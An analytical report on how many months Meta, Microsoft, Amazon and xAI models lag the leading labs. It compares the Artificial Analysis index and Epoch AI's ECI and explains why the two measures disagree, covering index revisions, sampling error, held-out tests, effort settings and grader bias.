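The comparison with OpenAI changed most. On version 4.3, Muse Wonder Full was three points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. On version 5, GPT-6 Astra had 57 points, putting Meta's model at least seven behind. GPT-6 Astra had been on the index since at least 7 September, so by the new version Meta's lag at release was at least five weeks instead of 20 days. The lag could be much longer, since an older model may have scored as high.

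An older Muse model shows the same effect with exact scores. The higher-effort version of Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48 on version 4.3 and 37 on version 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3*. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on both version 4.3.2, a minor update to 4.3, and version 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. The gap between the two models roughly doubled, from about 10 points to 21.

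The change of tests is probably part of the reason. Artificial Analysis dropped GDPval-AA, a test of office work on which Muse Spark 1.3 had clearly improved over its predecessor, and added Terminal-Bench-Science, on which the best OpenAI and Anthropic models scored around 60%. Version 5 also relies more on held-out tests, so a developer that had tuned its models to public benchmarks would lose ground. The total scores alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, and Moonshot's Kimi also lost ground on version 5.

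At launch, Meta compared Muse Wonder Full with the older Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks it had targeted in the later stages of training and on tasks it had not. Meta said that, for a given score on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted ones than the trend for Muse Spark 1.3 would predict. It credited this to a larger and stronger base model.

The version 5 results fit that claim fairly well. On version 4.3, Muse Wonder Full was eight points ahead of the best Muse Spark. On version 5, even the weaker Muse Wonder is seven points ahead of it. Meta's new models kept most of their advantage over its old ones when the tests changed, but Meta lost ground against rivals' models, which its experiment did not cover.

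Neither Muse Wonder model had a published ECI score by early December 2026. The highest score in the September table is 162.48, for Claude Fable 5, which came out about four months before Muse Wonder. For Meta to have been less than four months behind on the ECI, Muse Wonder Full would have to score higher than that, at least seven points above Muse Spark 1.2. Meta's previous gain of 2.6 points took four months, though a larger base model could well bring a bigger jump.

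Meta's near-lead was also brief. On 28 October, one day after version 5 appeared, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place on it.

### Meta's own comparison

Meta's launch material presents the Muse Wonder series as state of the art on personal and professional agents, memory and coding. *Meta's Chart Has Muse Wonder 4.1 Points Ahead on Its Own Benchmark* (2026), an automated audit by the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, tallied the results against Claude Opus 5.5 in Meta's 14-row comparison table. Muse Wonder Full did better on eight rows and worse on six. Muse Wonder, the model that developers can build on, did better on five and worse on nine.

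Even by Meta's own figures, the stronger model was only slightly ahead and the other was behind. Counting the rows each model wins is crude, because a lead of a tenth of a point counts as much as a lead of twenty and every test has the same weight. But developers choose which tests go into their tables, so any bias in the selection probably favors their own models.

One of the rows is MemoryBench, a test that Meta built itself. Muse Wonder scored 85.6 on it, compared with 81.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 81.4 for GPT-6 Astra. Meta's description of the test omits the number of questions, so readers can't tell how much of the four-point lead might be luck. The Stochastic Parrot tried a small memory test of its own, but four rival models all scored 24 out of 24 and it could not run Muse Wonder, so Meta's claim remains unchecked.

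Meta also warned, in its notes on how it tested the first Muse Spark, that its tools and instructions might not suit other companies' models and that its results might therefore understate what those models can do. This could happen even if Meta tested them in good faith.

Comparing a developer's own scores with outside ones can mislead. *Life After Llama* reports that Muse Spark scored 39.9% on Humanity's Last Exam in an outside test and 58% in Meta's own. Neither figure is wrong, because they come from different modes of the model, but comparing Meta's 58% with an outside score for a rival would badly overrate Meta.

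Outside tests support one part of Meta's case for Muse Wonder Full. It led all models on GDP.pdf, where it got 33% of the questions fully right. GDP.pdf is one of the tests with the least weight in version 5.

### The model that developers could not buy

Muse Wonder Full, the model that came close to the lead on version 4.3, was available only to subscribers of Muse Code, Meta's coding product. Subscribers could use it from the first day, so it counts as a released model. But Meta did not offer it through the API, so other companies could not build it into their own software. For a business choosing a supplier, the relevant Meta model was Muse Wonder.

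Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gives Muse Wonder 44 points on version 5, six fewer than Gemini 4 Argon and two fewer than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Muse Wonder also lacked the price advantage that earlier Muse models had. It cost $6.95 per task on the index, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost $1.27 per task and scored 55, 11 points higher than Muse Wonder.

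Meta returned to low prices on 9 November with Muse Ember, a smaller model that scored 36 at $0.14 per task. Claude Haiku 5.5 got the same score for $0.41. Muse Ember scored within a point of the higher-effort Muse Spark 1.3, Meta's best model two months earlier, which cost $2.39 per task.

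## How far behind are the models Microsoft and Amazon build themselves?

Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026 includes one Amazon model and six from Microsoft, all released in December 2024 or earlier. By first match, Amazon was then about 21 months behind the leading labs and Microsoft about three. Both scores are so uncertain that either lag could be wrong by more than a year. Microsoft's own test results suggest that its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 was roughly six to 14 months behind when the company announced it in June 2026. The evidence on Amazon's new model, Ergo, doesn't support an estimate in months.

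### Which models count

This section excludes models that Microsoft and Amazon only resell. クラウド Watch's *AWSがAIエージェント基盤を6層で強化へ、OpenAI「GPT-6 Cyber」のBedrock提供も発表* (2026) reports that Amazon will offer OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber on Bedrock, its service for running AI models. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to its cloud customers and uses them in its Copilot assistant.

Some of Microsoft's releases are only partly its own work. MAI-DS-R1 was a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-R1, according to *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, so most of its ability came from a Chinese lab. Microsoft trained the Phi models itself, but it used distillation, meaning that they learned from the output of existing models, in this case OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 models. Phi's lag behind OpenAI therefore partly reflects how quickly Microsoft could transfer abilities that OpenAI had already built.

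The table below includes Phi and leaves out MAI-DS-R1. The lags are calculated from Epoch AI's September data.

| Model | Release date | ECI score | 90% interval | Points behind | Lag by first match | First-match lag across the interval | Lag by trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-small | 23 April 2024 | 121.60 | 114.66–124.42 | 6.0 | 13.3 months | 13.3 months or more | – |
| Nova Pro | 3 December 2024 | 123.85 | 111.11–126.62 | 12.8 | 20.7 months | 7.8 to 20.7 months or more | 19.1 months |
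| Phi-4 | 12 December 2024 | 131.04 | 125.27–132.37 | 5.6 | 3.0 months | 3.0 to 21.0 months | 5.9 months |

### Amazon's only score on the index

Nova Pro scored lower than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. GPT-4 is the oldest leading-lab model in the table, so 20.7 months is the longest lag measurable from the table for Nova Pro. The real lag could be longer if Nova Pro's true score is near the bottom of the interval. If its true score is at the top, the first leading-lab model to match it would be the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and the lag would be 7.8 months.

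Nova Pro's estimate is this imprecise mainly because it is based on so few test results. Its interval is 15.5 points wide, more than twice the width of the interval for Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released three days later. Epoch AI calculated the intervals by refitting the index to random draws from its collection of scores. Each score is missing from about 37% of the draws. A model with 20 scores loses at least half of them in about 16% of draws, compared with about 47% for a model with only four. The estimate then depends on whichever scores remain.

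The interval is also lopsided, extending almost 13 points below the central score but less than three above it. One or two poor results could cause this, because they lower the estimate sharply whenever a draw leaves out the better ones.

As with Llama 3.1 405B, a small error in Nova Pro's score can change its estimated lag by many months, because the frontier advanced slowly in 2023. A score of 126.19, equal to GPT-4's, would have put Nova Pro 20.7 months behind. If it had scored 126.20, the first model to match it would have been Claude 3 Opus, and the lag would have been 9.1 months.

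The gap in points is more reliable. Even at the top of its interval, Nova Pro scored ten points below OpenAI's o1-mini, the highest-scoring public model at the time. Amazon was clearly far behind in December 2024, by between eight months and almost two years.

### From Nova Premier to Ergo

Amazon followed with Nova Premier in 2025 and the Nova 2 models that December, but Epoch AI's September table includes neither. Nova Pro therefore still has the company's best score in the table, which puts Amazon's running lag at almost 42 months on 1 September 2026. Most of that figure comes from missing measurements, so it does not show a lack of progress.

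The other evidence from this period is thin, but it also puts Amazon outside the leading group. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI*, which covers models released up to the end of 2025, says frontier capabilities were concentrated at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and four Chinese companies. On Arena, Amazon's best entry was still 99 points below Google's in November 2026.

In July 2026, Amazon began retiring Nova models, including Premier and Omni, Constantin reported. That left the company without an up-to-date flagship until Ergo came out on 1 December.

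Amazon's open-weight model Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token. Amazon's results, reported by 金 (2026) in *刚刚，“云计算一哥”首个开源大模型发布！有美版DeepSeek那味儿了*, put Ergo second on DeepSWE and on AutomationBench-AA, a test of office workflows. It was behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on both but ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Ergo's second places on these two tests don't show that it is close to the frontier overall. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on both but scored 12 points below Claude Opus 5.5 on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index. In Amazon's own results, Ergo also trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by about 45 points on ProgramBench.

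Amazon also reported that Ergo beat every other US open-weight model in the comparison on all seven coding tests. This claim is limited because the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies.

If Ergo were about as capable as Kimi, it would score around 46 on version 5, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. But that is a guess based on two tests, so a lag calculated from it would look far more precise than it is.

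Ergo's clearer advantages are speed and price. It costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, half of what xAI charged for Grok 4.6. On Bedrock it produces more than 400 tokens per second in standard mode and up to 2,200 in a faster mode. In Amazon's internal software engineering test, the average task took 14.3 minutes and cost $1.41, reportedly about 50% faster and 10% cheaper than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

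### Phi-4: three months behind on paper

Microsoft's Phi models improved quickly on the ECI. Phi-1.5 scored 90.72 in September 2023, Phi-2 scored 107.41 that December, and Phi-3-small scored 121.60 in April 2024. Phi-4 scored 131.04 in December 2024. The first leading-lab models to score at least that high were o1-mini and o1-preview, released three months earlier.

The same jump in OpenAI's scores that shortened Grok-2's lag also shortened Phi-4's. If Phi-4 had scored about a point lower, the first model to match it would have been Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the lag would have been 5.7 months. At the bottom of Phi-4's interval, the first match is GPT-4 and the lag is 21 months.

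Phi-4's score may also overstate how useful the model is. Microsoft trained it largely on synthetic data, which is text written by other AI models. A developer can make such text resemble textbook explanations and exam questions with worked solutions. A small model trained on it gets a lot of practice at the kind of problem found in benchmarks, but less exposure to the untidy requests and obscure facts that come up in ordinary use.

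Arena's ratings fit this explanation. On the ECI, Phi-4 is two points above Llama 3.1 405B, a model with about 29 times as many parameters. On Arena, where people compare models' answers, the order was reversed. Phi-4 was 325th in November 2026 and the Llama model was 252nd, in rankings a few days apart.

This comparison can't separate the effect of synthetic data from the effect of size. Artificial Analysis found that open-weight models with more parameters reliably answer more factual questions correctly on its AA-Omniscience test, so Phi-4 might have disappointed users even if Microsoft had trained it on human writing. The two models' intervals on the ECI also overlap, so Phi-4 may not really be ahead there.

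Microsoft later avoided synthetic data when it trained the base model for MAI-Thinking-1, the first reasoning model it built without distilling or fine-tuning another developer's model. Microsoft AI argues in *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) that ability copied through distillation "lacks the steerability and robustness" needed for long-term improvement. The report doesn't test this claim on Phi and also promotes the new model, so it adds little to the evidence from Arena.

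### MAI: mostly Microsoft's own measurements

Microsoft introduced MAI-1-preview in August 2025. It trained the model on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to the technical notes in *MAI-1*. Arena rated the model at the time but no longer lists it, and the September ECI table contains no MAI model.

MAI-Thinking-1 followed on 2 June 2026 as a private preview. Few outsiders could test it, and *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* noted that nobody had yet published an independent evaluation. Microsoft opened a public preview on 12 August, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026).

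That leaves Microsoft's own results as the best starting point. The table shows selected scores from the technical report, in percent. Microsoft took the other models' scores from their developers' publications.

| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 97.0 | 95.6 | 99.8 | – | 93.1 |
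| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.2 | 89.9 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 82.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 73.5 | 79.6 | 80.8 | – | 73.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 52.8 | – | 53.4 | 57.7 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 46.0 | 59.1 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 46.4 |

On its launch page, Microsoft described MAI-Thinking-1 as "toe-to-toe" with Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 about four months earlier, so this test alone would suggest a lag of about that length. But MAI-Thinking-1 trails Claude Opus 4.6 by 19 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Microsoft explains that it did not train the model on tasks aimed specifically at working in a terminal. In the technical report, Microsoft says that the model "does not lead the field".

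DeepSeek V3.2 is the closest match to MAI-Thinking-1 in the table. MAI-Thinking-1 scores slightly higher on three of the four tests they share here and almost the same on the other. It also scores about four points higher on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems not in the table. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 146.47 on the ECI, a level OpenAI's o3 had passed in April 2025. If MAI-Thinking-1 were equally capable, it would have been 13.5 months behind when Microsoft announced it.

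Microsoft prefers to compare the model with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 152.16. The first model from a leading lab to reach that level was Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, so if Microsoft's model truly matched Sonnet 4.6, it would be 6.4 months behind. The actual lag is probably longer. When Microsoft ran both models on 14 further tests of knowledge, safety, health and other skills, its own model did better on four, the same on three and worse on seven.

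The resulting range of six to 14 months depends on the assumption that MAI-Thinking-1 falls between those two models on the ECI. Microsoft chose which results to publish, so the range may be too low. Counting from the public preview in August instead of the June announcement gives a range of about nine to 16 months.

Microsoft also asked professional raters to compare answers to 1,276 tasks without knowing which model had written them. MAI-Thinking-1 won 49% of its comparisons with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and lost 45%. It won 43% of its comparisons with Claude Opus 4.6 and lost 52%. Its advantage over Sonnet came from shorter, more relevant answers and a better style. The raters found no clear difference in accuracy, completeness or how well the models followed instructions. These results support the claim that the model is pleasant to use, but they are weaker evidence of how it would do on difficult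 technical work.

### Newer MAI models

In October 2026, Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2, a base model with 2.8 trillion parameters. A base model has been through the first and longest stage of training but has not yet been trained to work as an assistant. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, told employees that it was better than the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol and had needed a quarter of the computing power. 凤凰网科技's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026) reported the remarks, citing Business Insider.

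If Suleyman is right, Microsoft may have closed much of the gap in the first stage of training. But the comparison was private, and it measured how well the models predict patterns in information. It doesn't show how well a finished Microsoft model would perform, because later training adds much of a model's skill at reasoning and long tasks. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol three months earlier and had since moved on to GPT-6 Astra.

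MAI Code 2, released on 17 November, is a finished product, but only for programming. Microsoft AI put its coding quality at 98% of GPT-6.1 Sol's, at about 40% of the price. It also put the model's performance at 96% of Claude Opus 5.5's, which might suggest that Microsoft was nearly level with a model only eight weeks old.

However, a percentage of a rival's score can't be converted into a time lag. On DeepSWE, one of the four tests in Microsoft's average, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are only two points apart, although OpenAI released them more than four months apart. A 4% shortfall could therefore represent several months of progress.

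Microsoft's choice of tests may also make the model look stronger than it is. Microsoft used Terminal-Bench 2.1 and FrontierCode 1.1, according to TrustList's software directory page *MAI Code 2*. By then, Artificial Analysis was using Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode 2.0. Microsoft also says it has not yet tuned the model for fundamental science or very long tasks, both of which count heavily in version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index. TrustList found no independent test of MAI Code 2, so there isn't enough evidence to estimate its overall lag.

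### Staying behind on purpose

For a time, Microsoft intended to stay behind the frontier. In April 2025, Suleyman told CNBC that the company's strategy was to build models three to six months behind, because it was cheaper to let others go first. Microsoft could wait because it already had access to OpenAI's models for its products.

A company that chooses to lag may be able to move faster than its release dates suggest. But even the low end of the estimate for MAI-Thinking-1 is longer than the lag Suleyman had described, so Microsoft's plan to follow probably explains only part of the gap.

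By 2026, Microsoft's stated aim had changed. In April, Microsoft and OpenAI amended their partnership to make Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models non-exclusive. At Microsoft's developer conference in June, Microsoft AI said it was working toward "Humanist Superintelligence", which it described as state-of-the-art AI designed to serve people (transcript in Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026*, 2026). In November, it described its mission as building "the very best models in the world".

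Suleyman made a more modest claim to Reuters that month, saying that developing specialized models for different fields helped Microsoft catch up with its rivals while lowering costs, and that some of these models led on benchmarks, according to 凤凰网科技's *微软发布自研编程AI模型MAI Code 2，正面挑战OpenAI和Anthropic* (2026). One example is MAI Cyber 2 Flash, which Microsoft says beats GPT-6 Astra on a cybersecurity test called CyberGymE2E at less than 2% of the cost per task. A company can lead in a few such fields and still be many months behind on a general index.

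## Why do the measures disagree, and how large is the error?

When xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August 2026, the model tied with GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol 34 days earlier, so xAI seemed to be about one month behind. On the ECI, Grok 4.6 was six to seven months behind.

A small part of the difference comes from which model's release the lag is counted from. By strict first match, the lag on the Artificial Analysis index is 2.1 months, counted from the release of Claude Fable 5. But Artificial Analysis (2026) noted on 16 June that nobody could use Claude Fable 5 at the time, which is a reason to count from GPT-5.6 Sol instead. Either way, the lags on the two indices differ by at least four months.

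Both indices place Grok 4.6 below Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They differ on how it compares with GPT-5.6 Sol and the leading labs' spring models. On the Artificial Analysis index, Grok 4.6 scored several points higher than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On the ECI, it scored 2.5 points lower than GPT-5.5 and 1.6 points lower than Claude Opus 4.8.

### Is it just chance?

Other models besides Grok 4.6 have this discrepancy. The table compares first-match lags at release for six models from xAI and Meta. The last column shows how short the ECI lag would be if the follower's true score were at the top of Epoch AI's 90% interval.

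| Model | Lag on the Artificial Analysis index | Lag on the ECI | Difference | ECI lag at the top of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | none | 2.8 months | 2.8 months | none |
| Muse Spark | 2.0 months | 4.6 months | 2.6 months | 1.1 months |
| Grok 4.5 | 2.5 months | 6.9 months | 4.4 months | 5.0 months |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 4.1 months | 6.9 months | 2.8 months | 4.1 months |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 3.4 months | 5.9 months | 2.5 months | 5.0 months |
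| Grok 4.6 | 2.1 months | 6.2 months | 4.1 months | 5.3 months |

Sampling error in the ECI score could account for the whole difference for Grok 4, Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1, but not for the other three models. Grok 4.6 would have needed more than 161.71 points to be 2.1 months behind on the ECI, and its interval ends at 158.27. The interval for GPT-5.6 Sol starts at 158.72 in Epoch AI's September table, so the two models' intervals don't overlap.

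The direction of the differences is also hard to attribute to chance, because the Artificial Analysis lag is shorter in all six cases, by 3.2 months on average. However, the cases are not independent. Several of the models are measured against the same few OpenAI releases, so an error in one of those releases' scores would affect more than one case.

Sampling error in the Artificial Analysis index can't explain the gap either. Terminal-Bench 2.1 had 89 tasks and counted for 16% of the index in August. If a model solves 88% of them, its score has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, or half a point on the whole index. The other tests might bring the total error to a point or two. But any score from about 59 to 62 would have given Grok 4.6 the same lag of 2.1 months, because no leading-lab model released before Claude Fable 5 had scored that high.

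Part of the difference is unrelated to Grok and probably arises because the two indices use different models to define the frontier. If Grok 4.6 had tied with GPT-5.6 Sol on the ECI too, its lag there would still have been 3.6 months, because GPT-5.5 Pro, a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI lets use more computing power on each answer, had passed that level on 23 April. Artificial Analysis named Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as the best available models in June and did not mention GPT-5.5 Pro.

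Removing the Pro models from Epoch AI's table cuts the lags of Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark 1.1 to about five months. The average difference between the indices then falls from 3.2 months to 2.6. Grok 4.6's lag does not change, because the first model to match it was GPT-5.3 Codex.

### What the tests cover

In August, three agentic tests made up half of the Artificial Analysis index: GDPval-AA (20%), Terminal-Bench 2.1 (16%) and the simulated bank (14%). Grok 4.6 was at or near the top on all three. Artificial Analysis noted that the model's best results came from agentic work rather than what it calls static reasoning.

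The size of the effect is easiest to see on GDPval-AA, where Grok 4.6 had a rating of 1,753 and GPT-5.5 had 1,531 in June. If Artificial Analysis converted these ratings into index points as it now does for AA-Briefcase, that test alone gave Grok 4.6 a 2.2-point advantage over GPT-5.5 on the index.

The ECI draws on a wider range of tests, and there is evidence that a single number can't fully describe what they measure. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the scores behind the index. This method finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most remaining variation.

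The analysis used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled in missing results from the most similar models. The first component captured about half of the variation. Its main weights were all positive and similar in size, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond. Models that did well on one of these tests usually did well on the others, which justifies combining the scores into an index.

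The second component was much smaller. It had positive weights for tests of computer use and office tasks, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35). Its weights were negative for a video test (−0.35), a visual physics test (−0.28) and the hardest mathematics (−0.26). The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, and GPT-5 had the lowest value, hence the name "Claudiness".

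The finding is statistically weak. Epoch AI compared the second component with those found in random data of the same shape and called it borderline significant. The analysis also predates every Grok and Muse model of 2026, so nobody has shown that Grok 4.6 would score high on this component. But the pattern would explain the puzzle, because a model can be better at agentic work than its general level suggests, and an index that gives weight to such work will then rank it higher.

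Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model performs at a level of 160 on agentic tests and 152 on everything else. Its overall score would be 156 if agentic tests had half the weight and 153.6 if they had a fifth. With the frontier rising one point every 26 days, that 2.4-point difference in weighting results would change the model's lag by about two months.

Another analysis by Epoch AI found that pairs of benchmarks rank models broadly similarly, with a median rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean identical rankings). Each benchmark's correlation with the ECI ranged from 0.46 to 0.96. These figures probably overstate how well benchmarks agree about close rivals, because many of the comparisons are between models released years apart, which almost any benchmark will rank correctly. A four-month lag depends on the order of models only a few points apart.

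Uneven ability as an explanation for the disagreement fits the two summer Grok models best. It fits the first Muse Spark badly, because that model was weak at agentic work but still looked better on the Artificial Analysis index, so chance is the simpler explanation in its case.

The measures may also disagree because a developer's lag differs from one skill to another. Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" world, where one underlying ability makes a model better at everything, from a "contingent" one, where developers have to work on each skill separately. It took the second component as a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. If that is right, xAI could really have been two months behind in office work and eight months behind in mathematics, and more data would not reduce the two figures to one.

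### Eight revisions in one year

A model's position also depends on the version of the index. The table follows the Artificial Analysis index through 2026, using the version history in the firm's methodology and its announcements.

| Version | Introduced | Main changes | Weight of held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | Added tests of office work, factual recall and physics research; removed three older tests | – |
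| 4.1 | 16 June | Harder agentic tests, with more weight on them | 20% |
| 4.1.1 | 6 August | New AI grader for three tests; corrected version of the bank test | 20% |
| 4.2 | 4 September | Added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf; removed GPQA Diamond | 40% |
| 4.3 | 7 September | Harder command-line tasks; AutomationBench-AA replaced the bank test | 45% |
| 4.3.1 and 4.3.2 | September | New AI judges, then a new way of calculating ratings | 45% |
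| 5.0 | 27 October | Two new tests, three revised ones and three removed | 60% |
| 5.0.1 | November | Corrected grading of the physics test | 60% |

Version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index lowered xAI's score much more than the leaders' scores. Grok 4.3 scored 53 at its launch in the spring and 38 on version 4.1. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 61 to 56, and GPT-5.5 fell from 60 to 55. The earlier scores for those two models come from a 31 May copy of the ranking in lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜*. Grok 4.3's gap to GPT-5.5 therefore grew from 7 points to 17 without any change in either model.

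Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also lost 11 points, from 57 to 46. The revision lowered the scores of models that were weak at long agentic tasks, even when they came from a leading lab. xAI then improved on those tasks, and Grok 4.6 scored 23 points higher than Grok 4.3 on the Artificial Analysis index but only 7 points higher than Grok 4.3 Beta on the ECI.

Even changing the grader can affect a model's score. Several of the tests have open-ended answers, which Artificial Analysis uses another AI model to grade. When it replaced three older graders with GPT-5.6 Luna and updated the bank test, most models' scores moved by less than a point, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, although the answers being graded were no better than before.

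This jump affected lag estimates less than its size suggests because the top models' scores rose too. In Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Fable 5 rose from 60 in mid-July to 62 by 12 August, GPT-5.6 Sol from 59 to 61, and Grok 4.5 from 54 to 56. If every model gains two points, the order and the lags stay the same, provided that all the scores come from the same version of the index.

Version 5 widened the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader from 3 points to 12, and Meta's Muse Wonder Full is no longer just behind the leader. Grok 4.6 seems to have lost more ground than Meta's model of the same period, the higher-effort Muse Spark 1.3. Grok trailed it by one point in early September and trails it by six on version 5.

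Revisions can't explain the original puzzle, because all the Artificial Analysis scores in that comparison come from the August version. But they make the result look less secure. The August version happened to suit Grok 4.6, and an analyst who waited until November would have found the model much further from the front.

The ECI also changes between editions, though by less. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro 153.99 points in an earlier edition and 153.06 in September 2026, a difference equal to about 24 days of progress at the recent rate.

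### Do followers do worse on questions they can't have seen?

Training on a benchmark's public questions, or on very similar ones, raises a model's score more than its ability. A trailing company that does this more than its rivals will appear closer to them than it is.

The best estimate of the effect comes from a 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. For each benchmark, the analysts set thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and recorded when the first closed model and the first open-weight model passed each one. This produced about 110 lags. Open-weight models had recently been four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

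The longer lag on the private tests may come partly from their subject rather than their secrecy, because all three benchmarks that the analysts classed as reasoning tests were private. Some of the supposedly private tests had also leaked to some degree. OpenAI, for example, had access to part of FrontierMath, which could have inflated the closed models' scores and therefore the gap.

A further problem applies only to open-weight models. People who run private tests often use outside hosting companies for Chinese models, so that the questions don't reach the developers. Those companies sometimes run a model slightly wrong, which lowers its score. xAI and Meta run their closed models themselves, which mostly removes this source of error.

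The result therefore applies only partly to xAI and Meta. Both have plenty of money and products that provide data from real use, and the analysts thought these advantages made large closed labs less dependent on benchmark scores. However, Meta has admitted to using special versions of Llama 4 for published results. For these two companies, four months is best treated as an upper limit on the extra lag in private tests, and the true figure could be close to zero.

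There is limited direct evidence from held-out tests, but it is fairly favorable for the summer models. On AA-Briefcase, whose tasks are private, Grok 4.6 had a rating of 1,577, about the same as Claude Fable 5 and behind the Claude Opus 5 models. That fits a lag of about two months. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Muse Spark 1.3 fourth on the same test in September, behind Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

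Grok 4.6 did even better on AutomationBench-AA, which has 657 private office workflows. Artificial Analysis reported 66.7% for Grok and 68.5% for GPT-6 Astra, which came out three weeks later. However, these scores include partial credit for unfinished workflows. A stricter measure counts only workflows completed in full without breaking a rule. On that measure, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.6%, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 32.1% and Claude Opus 5 scored 28.3%. No figure has been published for Grok.

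When version 4.2 doubled the weight of held-out tests, Meta still ranked third among labs and xAI fourth, ahead of Google. If Meta's and xAI's scores had come mainly from training on public questions, both companies should have dropped sharply.

Their later fall on version 5 probably had more to do with the new tests being harder and covering more science than with questions being kept private. The weight of held-out tests did rise again, which could suggest training to the test, but the open-weight models lost the most ground on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, whose questions are public. Whether the same holds for Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 is uncertain without their scores on each test.

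Private questions also protect only against memorizing answers. A company can still train its models on thousands of office tasks that resemble those in AA-Briefcase. That may be a good way to make a useful product, but it would raise scores on this kind of test more than it raises general ability. So the held-out results support the view that Grok 4.6 was good at agentic work, but they don't show that it was equally close to the frontier in other areas.

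### Effort, software and judges

Claude Opus 5.5, the best model on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, scores 58, but only 35 at its lowest effort setting. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, released three weeks earlier, scores 37 at its higher-effort setting. Depending on its effort setting, Opus 5.5 is either 21 points ahead of Meta's model or 2 points behind it.

The effect has grown as the tests have become longer. According to Artificial Analysis, the gap between scores at the lowest and highest settings grew from 20 points to 29 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and from 10 to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol, when version 5 of its tests replaced version 4.3.

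Both indices compare models at or near their best settings, which is meant to avoid the problem. This is a fair way to measure what a company has achieved, but the best setting differs between companies. In August, Artificial Analysis tested Grok 4.6 on its "high" setting and GPT-5.6 Sol on its "max" setting. A developer that offers an extra, very expensive setting will score higher than an equally skilled one that doesn't, and its rivals' lags will look longer.

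Agentic tests also need software that gives the model its task, runs its commands and returns the results. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis uses its own program, Stirrup, and allows a model up to 500 steps per task. It uses other programs for command-line tasks. Using the same software for every model makes the comparison even, but a model trained with different tools may do worse than it would in its developer's own product. This could lower the scores of leaders and followers alike.

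Small technical limits can decide whether an answer counts. Until September, Artificial Analysis stopped programs in SciCode, a scientific programming test, after 60 seconds. It then raised the limit to 300 seconds because it had been marking some correct but slow programs as wrong.

AI judges may favor answers from their own model family. To reduce this risk, Artificial Analysis grades AA-Briefcase with panels of three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If some of that bias remains, each of these labs benefits from it about a third of the time, while xAI and Meta never do. This would make the followers look worse on the Artificial Analysis index, but they look better there than on the ECI, so the bias can't explain why the two indexes disagree.

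The ECI includes developers' own reports, so its test conditions are less uniform, and Epoch AI listed better infrastructure for like-for-like comparisons as still to be developed. The ECI may therefore slightly overrate a model whose scores come mostly from its developer compared with one that only outsiders tested.

### What the index makers say

Neither organization presents its index as exact. Epoch AI called its work "just an early attempt" at combining benchmarks. Its later switch to a Bayesian method improves the estimate of a model's general capability but doesn't address the possibility that one number isn't enough to describe that capability.

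Artificial Analysis defends its frequent revisions by arguing that a stable index would stop being useful. It removed GPQA Diamond because the best models had nearly mastered it, and it gave private tests more weight to make the index harder to game. The firm says it held back changes during the summer's major launches. It stopped waiting in September because the best models were improving so fast.

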